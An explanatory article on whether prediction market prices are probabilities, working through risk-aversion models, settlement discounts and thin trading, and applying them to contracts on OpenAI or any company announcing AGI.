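# Reading prediction market prices on AGI and GDP growth as probabilities

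## When does a prediction market price equal a probability?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. What people will pay for a contract therefore depends on how likely they think the event is. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) traces the idea to a computer network at the University of Iowa, where prices in 1988 forecast the vote shares in the US presidential election better than opinion polls did. Two prominent markets today are Kalshi, which received a US federal licence in 2020, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain.

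Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, though each contract on it has its own wording. Forecasters want market prices for AGI's arrival because experts disagree widely about the date, and a price combines the opinions of many traders, who have backed them with money, into one number. It is harder to tell whether that number is a probability than the markets' websites suggest.

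### Shares, order books and the usual reading

In a binary contract, a YES share pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO share pays $1 if it does not. One share of each, called a complete set, pays $1 whatever happens. On Polymarket a user can split $1 into a complete set at any time, or merge a set back into $1.

That exchange ties the two prices together, as Gjerstad (2004) argues in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*. Suppose YES sells for 17 cents and NO for 86. Anyone can then split a dollar into a YES share and a NO share, sell both for $1.03 and keep 3 cents. If the two prices add up to only 97 cents, anyone can buy both shares, merge them into a dollar and again keep 3 cents. Such opportunities are rare, so a NO share costs roughly $1 minus the price of a YES share, and selling YES at 15 cents amounts to buying NO at 85.

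Users, rather than either company, set the price by posting offers to buy or sell shares. The order book is the list of offers still open. The bid is the highest price anyone offers to pay for a YES share, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell one. If the bid is 34 cents and the ask is 40, Polymarket displays the midpoint, 37 cents, and describes it as a 37% probability, although a buyer has to pay 40 cents and a seller gets 34. When the gap between the bid and the ask is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead.

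Kalshi's headline percentage is always the price of the last trade. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce its order book for a contract on whether US consumer price inflation would exceed 0.3% in April 2025, six days before the figure came out. YES was on offer at 32 cents and NO at 72, which puts the best bid for YES at 28. The last trade had also been at 28 cents, so the page showed 28%. The midpoint between the bid and the ask would have given 30%, and one more purchase of YES at the ask would have changed the headline to 32%. Only $33.60 worth of YES was on offer at 32 cents, and only $16.80 worth of NO at 72.

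People usually read a price as a percentage because of simple arithmetic. Someone who buys a YES share at 15 cents risks 15 cents to win 85. If the buyer thinks the event has probability q, the average profit per share is 0.85q − 0.15(1 − q) = q − 0.15, so the bet looks good to anyone whose q is above 15% and bad to anyone whose q is below it. The first group pushes the price up and the second pushes it down until the two sides balance. The resulting price is then read as a probability, so 15 cents becomes a 15% chance. Polymarket makes this inference under the heading "Prices Are Probabilities", and Kalshi translates 25 cents into 25%, or odds of 3 to 1.

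But the traders on the two sides disagree about the probability, and this arithmetic doesn't show whose estimate, or which average of their estimates, the price matches.

### Manski's challenge

The economist Charles Manski thought that advocates of prediction markets had passed over this point too quickly. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), he worked out the price in a market of risk-neutral traders, who care only about average profit, regardless of risk. Each trader has a fixed budget that is unrelated to their beliefs. A trader spends the whole budget on YES if q, their probability of YES, is above the price, and on NO if q is below it.

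Suppose 100 such traders have $100 each and the price is 33 cents. Every YES share needs a matching NO share. If 33 of the traders think the probability is above 33%, their $3,300 buys 10,000 YES shares. The other 67 have $6,700, which buys 10,000 NO shares at 67 cents. The market clears at this price only with that split, so a price of 33 cents is the 67th percentile of the traders' beliefs. In general, the proportion of traders whose belief exceeds the price π is π.

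The average belief can then be far from the price. Manski showed that when the price is π, the average belief may fall anywhere between π² and 2π − π². Gjerstad illustrates this with two groups of traders that both produce a price of 40 cents. In the first, three fifths of the traders put the chance just under 40% and the rest are certain the event will happen, so the average belief is about 64%. In the second, three fifths are certain it will not happen and the rest put the chance just over 40%, so the average is about 16%.

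Manski notes that prices near $0 or $1 give a narrower interval for the average belief than prices near 50 cents. This is true in percentage points, since the interval runs from 25% to 75% at a price of 50 cents and from about 2% to 28% at 15 cents. But for an unlikely event, ratios often matter more than percentage points, and the top of the second interval is about twelve times the bottom.

### The log-utility reply

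The weakness in Manski's model is that a trader who puts the chance at 34% when the price is 33 cents stakes everything, just as a trader who is certain does. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) instead models traders who dislike risk and choose how much to bet.

Their main case is logarithmic utility. Utility measures how much a level of wealth is worth to its owner. Under the logarithmic version, every doubling of wealth counts as an equal gain, and no gain is worth any risk of losing everything. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, point out that maximising logarithmic utility is the same as following the Kelly rule, a formula for sizing bets so that a gambler's money grows fastest in the long run.

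Let the trader have wealth y and belief q, and let x be the number of YES shares bought at price π. A negative x stands for selling. If the event happens, wealth becomes y + x(1 − π); if it does not, y − xπ. The trader picks x to maximise

q · log(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) · log(y − xπ).

At the best x, one more share must add as much expected utility in the first case as it takes away in the second. An extra dollar adds utility of 1 divided by wealth, so the condition is

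q(1 − π) / (y + x(1 − π)) = (1 − q)π / (y − xπ).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in x leaves

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)).

The trader buys when their belief q is above the price and sells when it is below, and the size of the bet is proportional to the gap between the two. With $1,000, a belief of 25% and a price of 15 cents, the formula gives 784 shares for about $118, whereas Manski's trader would spend the full $1,000.

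The market clears when purchases and sales cancel, which means that the x's of all traders add up to zero. The factor π(1 − π) is the same for everyone and drops out. What remains is that the sum of y(q − π) over all traders is zero, or

π = (sum of y × q) / (sum of y).

The price is the average belief, with each belief weighted by its holder's wealth. If wealth and belief are unrelated, the price is the simple mean. In the example, a doubter with $1,000 and a belief of 5% would want to sell exactly 784 shares at 15 cents, and 15% is the mean of 25% and 5%. If the believer had $3,000 instead, the price would rise to 20 cents even with both beliefs unchanged.

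Wolfers and Zitzewitz see a possible virtue in weighting beliefs by wealth, since people who judge well should grow rich and so count for more. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a version of this for markets that repeat. In one of their simulations, a hundred Kelly bettors never revised their beliefs over fifty rounds, yet the price closely followed the event's observed frequency, purely because money moved from poor forecasters to good ones. The arrival of AGI is not a repeated event, so the weights in a market on it come from wealth that traders made elsewhere, which may or may not reflect good judgement about AI.

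The mean belief can also differ from the true probability, and no result about prices rules this out. According to Wolfers and Zitzewitz, averaging beliefs is an efficient way to recover the probability if each belief is a private signal with random, normally distributed error, but averaging does not remove errors that everybody shares.

### Other attitudes to risk

Economists often measure risk aversion with a number, γ (the coefficient of relative risk aversion), which is 0 for Manski's traders, 1 for log utility and higher for more cautious people. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated the price for a range of γ values, with beliefs spread evenly over 10 percentage points, and found that it was usually within a percentage point of the mean belief. The price is pulled towards 50 cents when γ is below 1 and towards $0 or $1 when γ is above 1. The gap between the price and the mean belief grows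 as beliefs spread out and is largest near the ends of the scale. Gjerstad independently reached the same log-utility result and put the error at under 0.8 cents for common estimates of γ, provided beliefs cluster around a single peak and average between 30% and 70%.

The price can differ more from the traders' average belief when prices are low and disagreement is sharp. In the earlier example of a believer at 25% and a doubter at 5%, with equal wealth, the market clears at their average of 15 cents under log utility. It clears at about 17.7 cents if γ is 0.5, and at about 12.8 cents if γ is 3.

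Survey data also count against Manski's version. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a share in George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents on the exchange Tradesports, while about 62% of people told pollsters that Bush was the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz worked out which average belief could produce both figures. Across seven attitudes to risk and three shapes of belief distribution, that average ranged from 54.2% to 58.6%, and it was furthest from the price under all-or-nothing betting. They acknowledge that a price near 50 cents is an easy test of whether price matches average belief.

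Wolfers and Zitzewitz had richer data from a football contest whose players had entered 1.4 million probability estimates. There, prices were further from 50 cents than the average belief, and γ = 5 fitted best. In a consumer survey on the chance that a stock fund would gain at least 10% in a year, answers averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 25 points, and a γ of 1 or 2 matched option prices. They do not treat these results as a solid measure of risk aversion, but the survey is a useful warning that opinions on economic questions can differ widely.

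*Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) provides theorems for the patterns in these simulations. If traders share the same wealth and utility function, log utility is the only function under which price equals mean belief for every possible distribution of beliefs. If beliefs are distributed symmetrically around their mean, the direction of the error depends on γ. When γ is below 1, unlikely events are overpriced and likely ones underpriced (the favourite-longshot bias); when γ is above 1, the pattern reverses. The football data suggest the reverse pattern, but Bürgi and colleagues found the favourite-longshot bias on Kalshi. A reader therefore cannot tell from theory alone whether to adjust a low price up or down.

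Their counterexamples are more worrying for a subject on which people divide into camps:

- Three quarters of the traders believe 10% and one quarter believe 90%, with γ = 0.5. The mean belief is 30% and the price 27.2 cents, so the unlikely event is too cheap, against the usual pattern.
- One trader believes 10%, another believes 90%, and the second is three times as averse to risk. The mean is 50%, but the price is 25 cents, because the bolder trader bets more.
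- Contracts divide a question into three outcomes. Two traders both give the first outcome 20% but disagree about the other two, one splitting the remainder 10–70 and the other 70–10. With a utility function under which wealth does not affect the taste for risk, He and Treich's formula prices the first outcome at about 27 cents. A simple YES/NO contract on that outcome would have cost 20.

The last case matters wherever an exchange splits a forecast into bands, by year or by growth rate. Contracts that pay in proportion to a number raise a related difficulty. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy* (He and Treich, 2012), an earlier version of the work, gives an example in which even log-utility traders price such a contract at 2.227 when their mean forecast is 2.25. That error is small, but the paper calls the conditions for price to equal mean belief "very stringent".

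Bürgi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the models assume everybody trades at a single price, while a real order book has one price for buying and another for selling, and many exchanges charge fees. Up to April 2025, Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer 7 cents × P(1 − P) per share, where P is the price in dollars. With that fee, YES on the inflation contract above costs about 33.5 cents and NO about 73.4 cents. Anybody who puts the chance between 26.6% and 33.5% has no reason to accept either offer. They can still post a new offer and wait, but they can't profitably correct the price immediately.

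### Fire insurance and the value of a dollar

The disagreements so far have concerned at most several percentage points. A larger problem comes from an assumption that Wolfers and Zitzewitz state at the outset, that the event affects traders' wealth only through the bet. This is close to true for a football match. When it is false, the price can differ from the probability by much more, as it does in fire insurance.

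A homeowner has $400,000, including a $300,000 house with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year. The expected loss is $300 a year. Insurers charge more than that to cover staff and make a profit, and people still buy the policies. A homeowner with log utility who knows the odds would pay up to $554 a year for full cover. A fire would leave the owner with $100,000, and an extra dollar would then be worth four times as much to them as it is when they have $400,000. Economists call the value of one more dollar marginal utility, and it usually falls as a person gets richer. Insurance is worth more to the homeowner than the expected loss because it moves money from years when an extra dollar matters less to a year when it matters more.

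The same policy could be written as a prediction market contract, a YES share that pays $1 if the house burns down. The first share is worth about 0.4 cents to the uninsured owner. A stranger who read that price as a probability would conclude that the chance of fire was 0.4%, but the owner knows it is 0.1%. The 0.1% is the physical probability, the chance that the event will happen. The 0.4% is the risk-neutral probability, which comes from reading a price as if a dollar were worth the same in every outcome. "Risk-neutral" describes this way of reading the price, not the owner, who is far from risk-neutral.

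He and Treich work the same effect into the log-utility market. Let every trader have wealth w and receive a further amount Δ if the event happens, with a negative Δ for a loss. If m is the mean belief, the price becomes

π = w·m / (w + Δ(1 − m)).

When Δ = 0, this reduces to the earlier result. Suppose instead that the mean belief is 15% and the event would double everybody's wealth. Traders would then be richer when a YES share pays, so they value the payout less and the price drops to 8.1 cents. If the event would halve their wealth, they want YES shares as insurance and bid the price up to 26.1 cents. The second price is more than three times the first, even though beliefs are the same. This difference is far larger than those caused by swapping one plausible utility function for another.

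He and Treich note that the effect cancels out if some traders gain from the event and others lose, as long as the gains and losses average zero and are unrelated to the traders' beliefs. The price then equals the mean belief again. Fire insurance is affordable for a similar reason. A fire ruins one household, and an insurer can spread the loss among thousands of others that were untouched. But an event that makes nearly everybody richer or poorer at once leaves few unaffected people to take the other side. AGI might be such an event, and whether it would push the price up or down depends on whether a dollar is worth more or less once AGI has arrived.

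A contract on tomorrow's football match nearly meets the conditions under which price and mean belief agree. The wait is short, the result doesn't affect most people's savings, nobody disputes the score, and enough people trade to keep bid and ask close together. A contract on AGI or record economic growth may fail all of these conditions. Buyers may have to lock up their money for years, a cost that Polymarket offsets in eligible markets with a 4% annual reward that it can change at will. The event may change the wealth of everyone who trades on it. Two people who agree about what an AI system can do may still disagree about whether it satisfies the contract's wording, and then the price reflects their guesses about the ruling as well as the technology. If few people trade, the quoted price may rest on as little money as the $16.80 behind the inflation contract's best NO price.

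## What do the AGI contracts pay on, and how much trading stands behind their prices?

The main real-money contracts on AGI pay out when a company announces that it has built AGI, and nobody has to check whether the announcement is true. Kalshi registered one of its contracts with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, whose *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) lists it as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a later page in a crypto wallet through which people can trade the contract, drops the word "claim" from the title, but the rule below it still depends on an announcement.

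### The wording

Polymarket's contract covers OpenAI alone and ends on 31 December 2026. It pays if OpenAI or its official representative announces that the company has built AGI. Official information from OpenAI is the main evidence, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". ClearMarket grades contracts on how clearly their rules settle the outcome. Its *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) gives this one a C, partly because the rule doesn't cover a conflict between its sources. A YES share cost 12 cents on 3 June 2026.

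Kalshi's OpenAI series consists of nearly identical contracts with different deadlines, and Kalshi accepts evidence only from OpenAI. In April 2026, YES cost 15 cents for an announcement before 2027, 26 cents for one before 2028 and 44 cents for one before 2030.

A separate Kalshi series pays if any company announces that it has achieved AGI, and its rules on wording are much stricter. Under the rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must state explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. At least two of the listed business news sources must cover the company, which presumably prevents a trader from founding a company to make the claim. Kalshi can confirm the announcement from the company itself, US securities filings or any of 19 news organisations. In June 2026, YES cost 64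 cents for an announcement before 2029, 71 cents before 2030 and 73 cents before 2031.

Some questions are about AGI itself, but people answer them without staking real money. Manifold, where users trade with play money, has a question titled *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* It requires a publicly demonstrated system that matches human experts in at least five fields and adapts to new tasks without retraining, among other conditions. It stood at 50%, with only 291 units of play money traded. In late 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Manifold's traders thought AGI equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. The six-year gap between these even-odds answers shows how much depends on the date and wording of the question, and on who is trading. Metaculus collects forecasts and scores them for accuracy, but nobody trades there, so its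 numbers are not prices.

These sites settle their contracts on AGI itself rather than on an announcement of it, so somebody has to judge whether a system performs like an expert. That is much harder than checking whether a company's statement contains the word "achieved". AGI has no official statistic like the ones that can settle contracts on GDP growth.

### From an announcement to AGI

A forecaster who wants the probability of AGI has to work back from the probability of an announcement. Let h be the chance that a qualifying announcement comes before the deadline if AGI exists by then, and f the chance that one comes if it does not. An announcement happens either with AGI, which has probability P(AGI) × h, or without it, which has probability (1 − P(AGI)) × f. Adding the two gives

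P(announcement) = P(AGI)h + (1 − P(AGI))f.

The right-hand side equals f + P(AGI)(h − f). Subtracting f and dividing by h − f leaves

P(AGI) = (P(announcement) − f) / (h − f).

Suppose the price is 13 cents, and ignore every other reason it might differ from a probability. If h is 60% and f is 5%, then P(AGI) is 0.08 / 0.55, or about 15%. This is close to the price only because two errors nearly cancel. The chance of AGI that nobody announces lowers the price by about 5.8 points, and the chance of an announcement without AGI raises it by about 4.3.

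Other guesses for h and f, with the price still at 13 cents, give very different values of P(AGI):

| | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 30% | 41% | 32% | 15% |
| h = 60% | 20% | 15% | 6% |
| h = 90% | 13% | 9% | 4% |

If f were 13%, unfounded announcements alone would account for the whole price, and P(AGI) would be zero. When prices are low, a change of a few percentage points in f therefore has a proportionally large effect on the implied P(AGI).

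For a contract on one company, h may be well below 60%, because a rival might reach AGI first. The Information noted that Google DeepMind, not OpenAI, was the favourite in two Manifold markets. If OpenAI has AGI in only half of the cases where anyone has it by the deadline, and announces it in 60% of those, h is about 30%. The same price of 13 cents then implies a 32% chance that AGI exists somewhere.

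The any-company series has the opposite problem, since each additional company adds another chance of an unfounded announcement. If ten companies each had an independent 5% chance of making one, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That may explain part of the gap between Kalshi's 71 cents for any company before 2030 and its 44 cents for OpenAI, though the two prices are about two months apart. At 71 cents, with h at 90%, P(AGI) is 62% if f is 40%, and 37% if f is 60%.

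There is no market price for h or f, so a forecaster has to estimate them from how companies behave. Company behavior in the autumn of 2026 is an unusually good case to estimate from.

### What makes a company announce

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Tech Trenches, *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*). The launch materials contained no formal claim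 that OpenAI had achieved AGI (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

This gives holders of Polymarket's YES shares a respectable argument. Brockman is an official representative, and the press did report that AGI had arrived. The headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) is close to what the rule requires. The argument for NO seems stronger, because a reporter offered Brockman the chance to make the announcement and he gave a personal opinion instead. It is stronger still under Kalshi's any-company wording, because "the AGI era" is not an explicit statement that OpenAI has achieved AGI.

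The contract depended on how Brockman, an executive, chose to answer a question. If he had said yes, a YES share would have been worth $1, even though the model would have been the same.

Payment also depends on who rules on the answer. Polymarket uses UMA, a blockchain system in which an approved person proposes the outcome and the proposal stands unless somebody challenges it. If a dispute goes far enough, holders of UMA's token vote. So h and f have to include the chance that the judges accept an ambiguous statement or reject a sincere one. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that traders have coined a rude word for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses the bet on a technicality in the rules.

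OpenAI used to have a financial reason to care about what counted as AGI, because its agreement to share revenue with Microsoft was to end once it reached AGI. Tech Trenches cites press reports that the 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. The companies changed the terms in April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), the payments now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis of the new terms, concludes that the AGI clause is gone.

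The effect on f could go either way. OpenAI can no longer escape those payments by declaring AGI, which removes a motive for an early announcement. But a declaration no longer risks a legal fight with its largest partner, so executives can use the term more freely. Brockman's answer, which began with the missing contractual trigger, fits the second effect. A reader who estimated h and f before April 2026 should estimate them again.

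A company that says it has built AGI gets attention whether or not others agree, which raises f. Embarrassment about the term lowers h, because an executive who thinks it is meaningless may decline to use it even for a system that deserves it. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to dismissing AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" days before the launch.

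Disputed definitions make it easier both to claim AGI too early and to avoid claiming it at all. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Business Standard, reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. Some executives have accepted much easier tests in conversation. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about an AI that could start and run a technology company worth over $1 billion. Huang replied "I think we've achieved AGI", then added that Fridman had not said the company must last. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) also reports that Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

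The any-company contracts were still trading days after Huang's remark, and again in June, so the remark had not settled them. The rule requires a company to say that it has achieved AGI itself, and it isn't clear whether Huang's "we" meant Nvidia or humanity. In September, Huang again declared that AGI had arrived, this time about OpenAI's model (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Such loose claims are much more common than strict announcements, so f depends heavily on how literally the judges read the rule.

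### Reading a ladder of dates

Contracts on the same event with successive deadlines form a ladder. An announcement before 2027 also counts as one before 2028, so the difference between the two prices is the implied chance of a first announcement during 2027. In Kalshi's OpenAI series from April 2026, that chance is 26 − 15 = 11%. The implied chance for 2028 and 2029 together is 44 − 26 = 18%, which leaves 56% for later or never.

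The years are easier to compare if we exclude cases in which OpenAI has already made its announcement. At the April prices, OpenAI has an 85% chance of reaching the start of 2027 without one and a 74% chance of reaching the start of 2028 without one. The difference is 11 points, which is 13% of 85. A 13% chance in each of the next two years would bring 74% down to 56%, which matches the ladder. From 2027 onwards, these prices therefore imply a steady 13% chance each year that OpenAI makes the announcement if it hasn't already.

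These are still chances of an announcement, so the formula for P(AGI) has to be applied to each price before subtracting, and h and f need not be the same for each deadline. With h at 60% and f at 5% throughout, the chance of AGI is 18% before 2027 and 38% before 2028, which puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 at 20 points. But f may be higher for the later deadline, because there is more time for unfounded claims. If it is 10% for that deadline, the chance of AGI before 2028 falls to 32% and the chance for 2027 falls to 14 points.

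The any-company ladder is much less tidy. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) recorded its prices on 28 March 2026, and Solflare's figures from June cover three of the same deadlines:

| Announcement by any company | 28 March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2028 | 51% | not listed |
| Before July 2028 | 48% | not listed |
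| Before 2029 | 56% | 64% |
| Before 2030 | 57% | 71% |
| Before 2031 | 62% | 73% |

In March the contract with the later of the two 2028 deadlines was cheaper than the one with the earlier deadline, which would imply a −3% probability that the first announcement comes between April and June. In principle a trader could profit by buying YES on the July contract at 48 cents and NO on the April contract at 49. The pair costs 97 cents and pays $1, or $2 if the first announcement falls between the two deadlines.

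A trader may not be able to make this profit in practice, because these are last-trade prices and nobody may still be selling at them. At the rate Kalshi charged until April 2025, fees on the two purchases would come to about 3.5 cents, more than the guaranteed gain of 3 cents. The trader's money would also be tied up until 2028. A ladder can therefore stay out of order for some time even if no trader is making a mistake.

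The yearly figures are less reliable than the prices. Between March and June, the price for each of the three shared deadlines rose by 8 to 14 points, a large but believable change. Over the same months, the implied chance of a first announcement in 2029 rose from 1% to 7%, while the chance for 2030 fell from 5% to 2%. It is hard to think of any news that would take 2030 from five times as likely as 2029 to less than a third as likely.

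Errors in two prices can add up when one is subtracted from the other. If each last trade may be 3 cents away from a fair price, the difference may be off by 6, so June's 7% for 2029 is compatible with anything from 1% to 13%. The last trades may also come from different days, so the difference may partly reflect a change of opinion between those days. If one contract jumps 30 cents and its neighbours don't move, one period gains 30 points and the next loses 30. A reader can remove a small reversal by averaging the two prices, but averaging 51 and 48 gives those three months a probability of zero. Wider bands, such as "before 2029" and "2029 or 2030", are safer than single years.

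### How little money sets the price

Trading records for Polymarket's contract show how few people may set a quoted probability. In June 2026 Struct, a site that tracks trades on the exchange, counted 504 traders and 3,371 transactions since the contract opened. Total volume was about $78,000, or roughly $155 per trader, and the offers open at the time totaled $9,139. Volume counts a share each time it changes hands, so it usually overstates open interest, the value of the contracts people still hold.

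Other bets on the AI industry attract far more money. The Polymarket contract on the timing of Anthropic's stock market listing had drawn $6 million by 28 October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). That is about 77 times what the AGI contract had drawn by June. Bets on which company will have the best model at the end of a month also run into the millions. Bettors evidently prefer AI questions that settle soon and clearly.

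The latest eleven trades in Struct's record took place over about six days and totaled some 330 shares. The largest was for 118 YES shares worth $13.70, and the smallest was for just over one share, worth 16 cents. At least one of the same two accounts took part in every trade. One kept selling NO at 88 cents, which is equivalent to bidding 12 cents for YES, and the other kept selling YES at 13 cents.

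The gap between 12 and 13 cents was narrow because two people had left offers open, and hardly anybody had traded against them. On a busy exchange, a gap that narrow would suggest that many traders agree. Here, if either person had withdrawn their offer, the displayed probability could have moved by several points without any news about AI. The price isn't necessarily wrong, since the hundreds of other traders could have bought or sold if they had found it absurd. But correcting a 3-cent error on a hundred shares earns $3, and few people will study OpenAI's plans for that. Some exchanges pay traders to keep offers open, which narrows the gap but doesn't by itself attract better-informed traders.

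Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are similar, which is somewhat reassuring. In late 2025, The Information found contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI during 2026 priced between 11% and 15% on the two exchanges, and the prices from April and June 2026 fall in the same range. However, traders on each exchange can see and copy the other's price.

Insiders are another reason to keep offers small. OpenAI's staff can know about an announcement before it happens, and a few of them decide whether to make one. Anyone who leaves an offer to sell YES at 13 cents risks selling to someone who already knows an announcement is coming. Sellers can protect themselves by offering fewer shares or asking a higher price, but both make the market thinner.

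Kalshi's rules for the any-company series ban trading by anyone with material non-public information and by employees of the organisations whose reports can settle the contract. The Information described AI companies rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Enforcement is harder on Polymarket, where many accounts in the trading record are identified only by strings of letters and digits.

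Insider trading can make a price more accurate, and some economists defend it for that reason. On these contracts, it would mostly make the price a better predictor of the announcement. An employee who knows that the company will claim AGI next week can push the price of YES towards $1 without having any opinion on whether the claim is true. A reader who sees a sudden jump with no public news should therefore raise their estimate of f as well as P(AGI).

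## How does locking up money for years distort a price?

A dollar that arrives in four years is worth less than a dollar today, even if its arrival is certain, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. At 5% a year, 82 cents grows into a dollar in four years, so a buyer who wants a 5% return will pay at most 82 cents. That figure is the settlement discount, D. For a required return r and a wait of t years,

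D = 1 / (1 + r)ᵗ.

In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. For months the NO share cost about 96 cents (Gebele and Matthes 2026, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*). The buyers of NO probably had no doubt about the outcome and wanted to be paid for waiting, though the usual reading of that price is that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Anyone who put $1,000 into NO at that price would earn about 4.2%, but only after leaving the money on the exchange for most of a year. Some of the people who paid 4 cents for YES were presumably joking or gambling. Others may have hoped that holders of NO would want their cash back before the year was out, which would push NO down and YES up.

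Locking up money barely changes the price when the wait is short. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied Polymarket contracts on whether a company's earnings will beat analysts' forecasts. Most of these contracts last ten days or less. An investor who believes the chance is 60% and wants 4% a year would pay 59.9 cents for a ten-day contract. One who wants 20% a year would pay 59.7 cents for the same contract, but only 29 cents if it lasted four years.

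### Why traders stay out of long markets

Manski's risk-neutral traders learn the outcome at once. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) adds a delay. A trader with belief q then discounts the value of a YES share from q to qD, and buys it only if qD is above the price π. A NO share is worth (1 − q)D to the same trader and costs 1 − π. Many traders find neither share worth its price and keep their money.

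Suppose the wait is one year and everybody wants a 10% return, so D is about 0.91. When YES costs 80 cents, only people who put the chance above 88% will buy YES, and only people who put it below 78% will buy NO. The people who stay out are mostly those whose belief is somewhat above the price, so YES loses more buyers than NO and its price falls. When YES costs 20 cents, the thresholds are 22% and 12%, so NO loses more buyers and the price of YES rises.

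A long wait therefore pushes prices towards 50 cents if traders' beliefs cluster around a single peak. Page and Clemen simulated markets of 10,000 traders and found the same distortion whether the traders were risk-neutral or had log utility.

The evidence comes from 1,787 markets and more than 500,000 trades on Intrade, an exchange that ran mostly sports and political contracts. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4%. The errors were larger when a contract had more than 100 days left before it expired, which fits the model. But traders also tend to learn more as expiry approaches, and the data don't fully separate the two explanations.

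Only patient traders could have profited from the errors. Buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below 50 cents would have earned an average of 9.55% in the later half of the data, but a discount rate of 25% would have eliminated that gain.

Intrade's traders made trades outside the model's price limits. If everybody discounts by D, nobody pays more than D for either share, so with savings accounts at 5%, contracts with a year to run should never trade above 95 cents or below 5. Page and Clemen suggest that some of the traders who did this enjoyed gambling and that others wanted to influence the odds the public saw. The limits therefore describe what patient, profit-seeking traders would do, and a thin market may contain few of them.

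### Measuring the discount

Gebele and Matthes set out to measure D from Polymarket's own prices. They write the price of a share as

P = E[X] × D,

where X is the payout of $1 or nothing and E[X] is its average, which is the probability that the share pays. Their D covers more than lost interest. It includes anything else that makes a future dollar on Polymarket less attractive than cash, such as the difficulty of selling early and the risk that something goes wrong with the exchange.

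A price of 96 cents could mean a certain event with D at 0.96, or a 96% chance with no discount. To separate the two, Gebele and Matthes looked for contracts whose outcomes were almost certain. They began with all 323,342 markets that Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025, and kept the 62,291 that lasted more than two weeks and met their requirements for trading volume and price records. They then narrowed these to the 36,349 in which YES or NO stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, and dropped contracts whose prices later reversed sharply. Most of these markets belonged to events with several linked outcomes, whose prices follow different arithmetic, so they left those out when estimating D.

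Some of these contracts still traded below $1 partly because traders had doubts. The estimates therefore use only the highest prices for each number of days before settlement, on the assumption that traders doubt those shares least. If the highest price 250 days before settlement is 97 cents, D for 250 days is about 0.97. Any remaining doubt makes the implied return too high.

The implied return depends on how strictly "highest" is defined. The very top prices imply an average return of 3.06% a year, while two looser cut-offs imply 4.36% and 6.89%. Compounded over four years, the lowest and highest of these rates give D values of 0.89 and 0.77, so 5% is a reasonable rate for a worked example. Applying it to four years is an extrapolation, though, because the study groups all waits longer than 180 days together, and the implied rate varied with the length of the wait.

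Gebele and Matthes then tested whether the discount explains why near-certain contracts look too cheap when settlement is far away. In 154,298 daily prices of 90 cents or more, the average gap between payout and price grew by about 0.017 cents for each extra day until settlement, or 6 cents over a year. They call this slope the horizon gradient. When they divided each price by the estimated D, the gradient shrank by 48% with the lowest of the three rates, 60% with the middle one and 88% with the highest. It shrank by 56% to 93% when they estimated D from one set of events and applied it to others.

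The 48% figure is more credible than the 88% figure. A higher assumed return always removes more of the slope, and the looser cut-offs include more contracts that traders had real doubts about. Dropping contracts with sharp reversals is also a problem, because traders could not know in advance which ones would reverse. The remaining contracts were safer than they looked at the time, so dropping the others exaggerates how cheap they were, especially for contracts with longer to run, which have more time to reverse.

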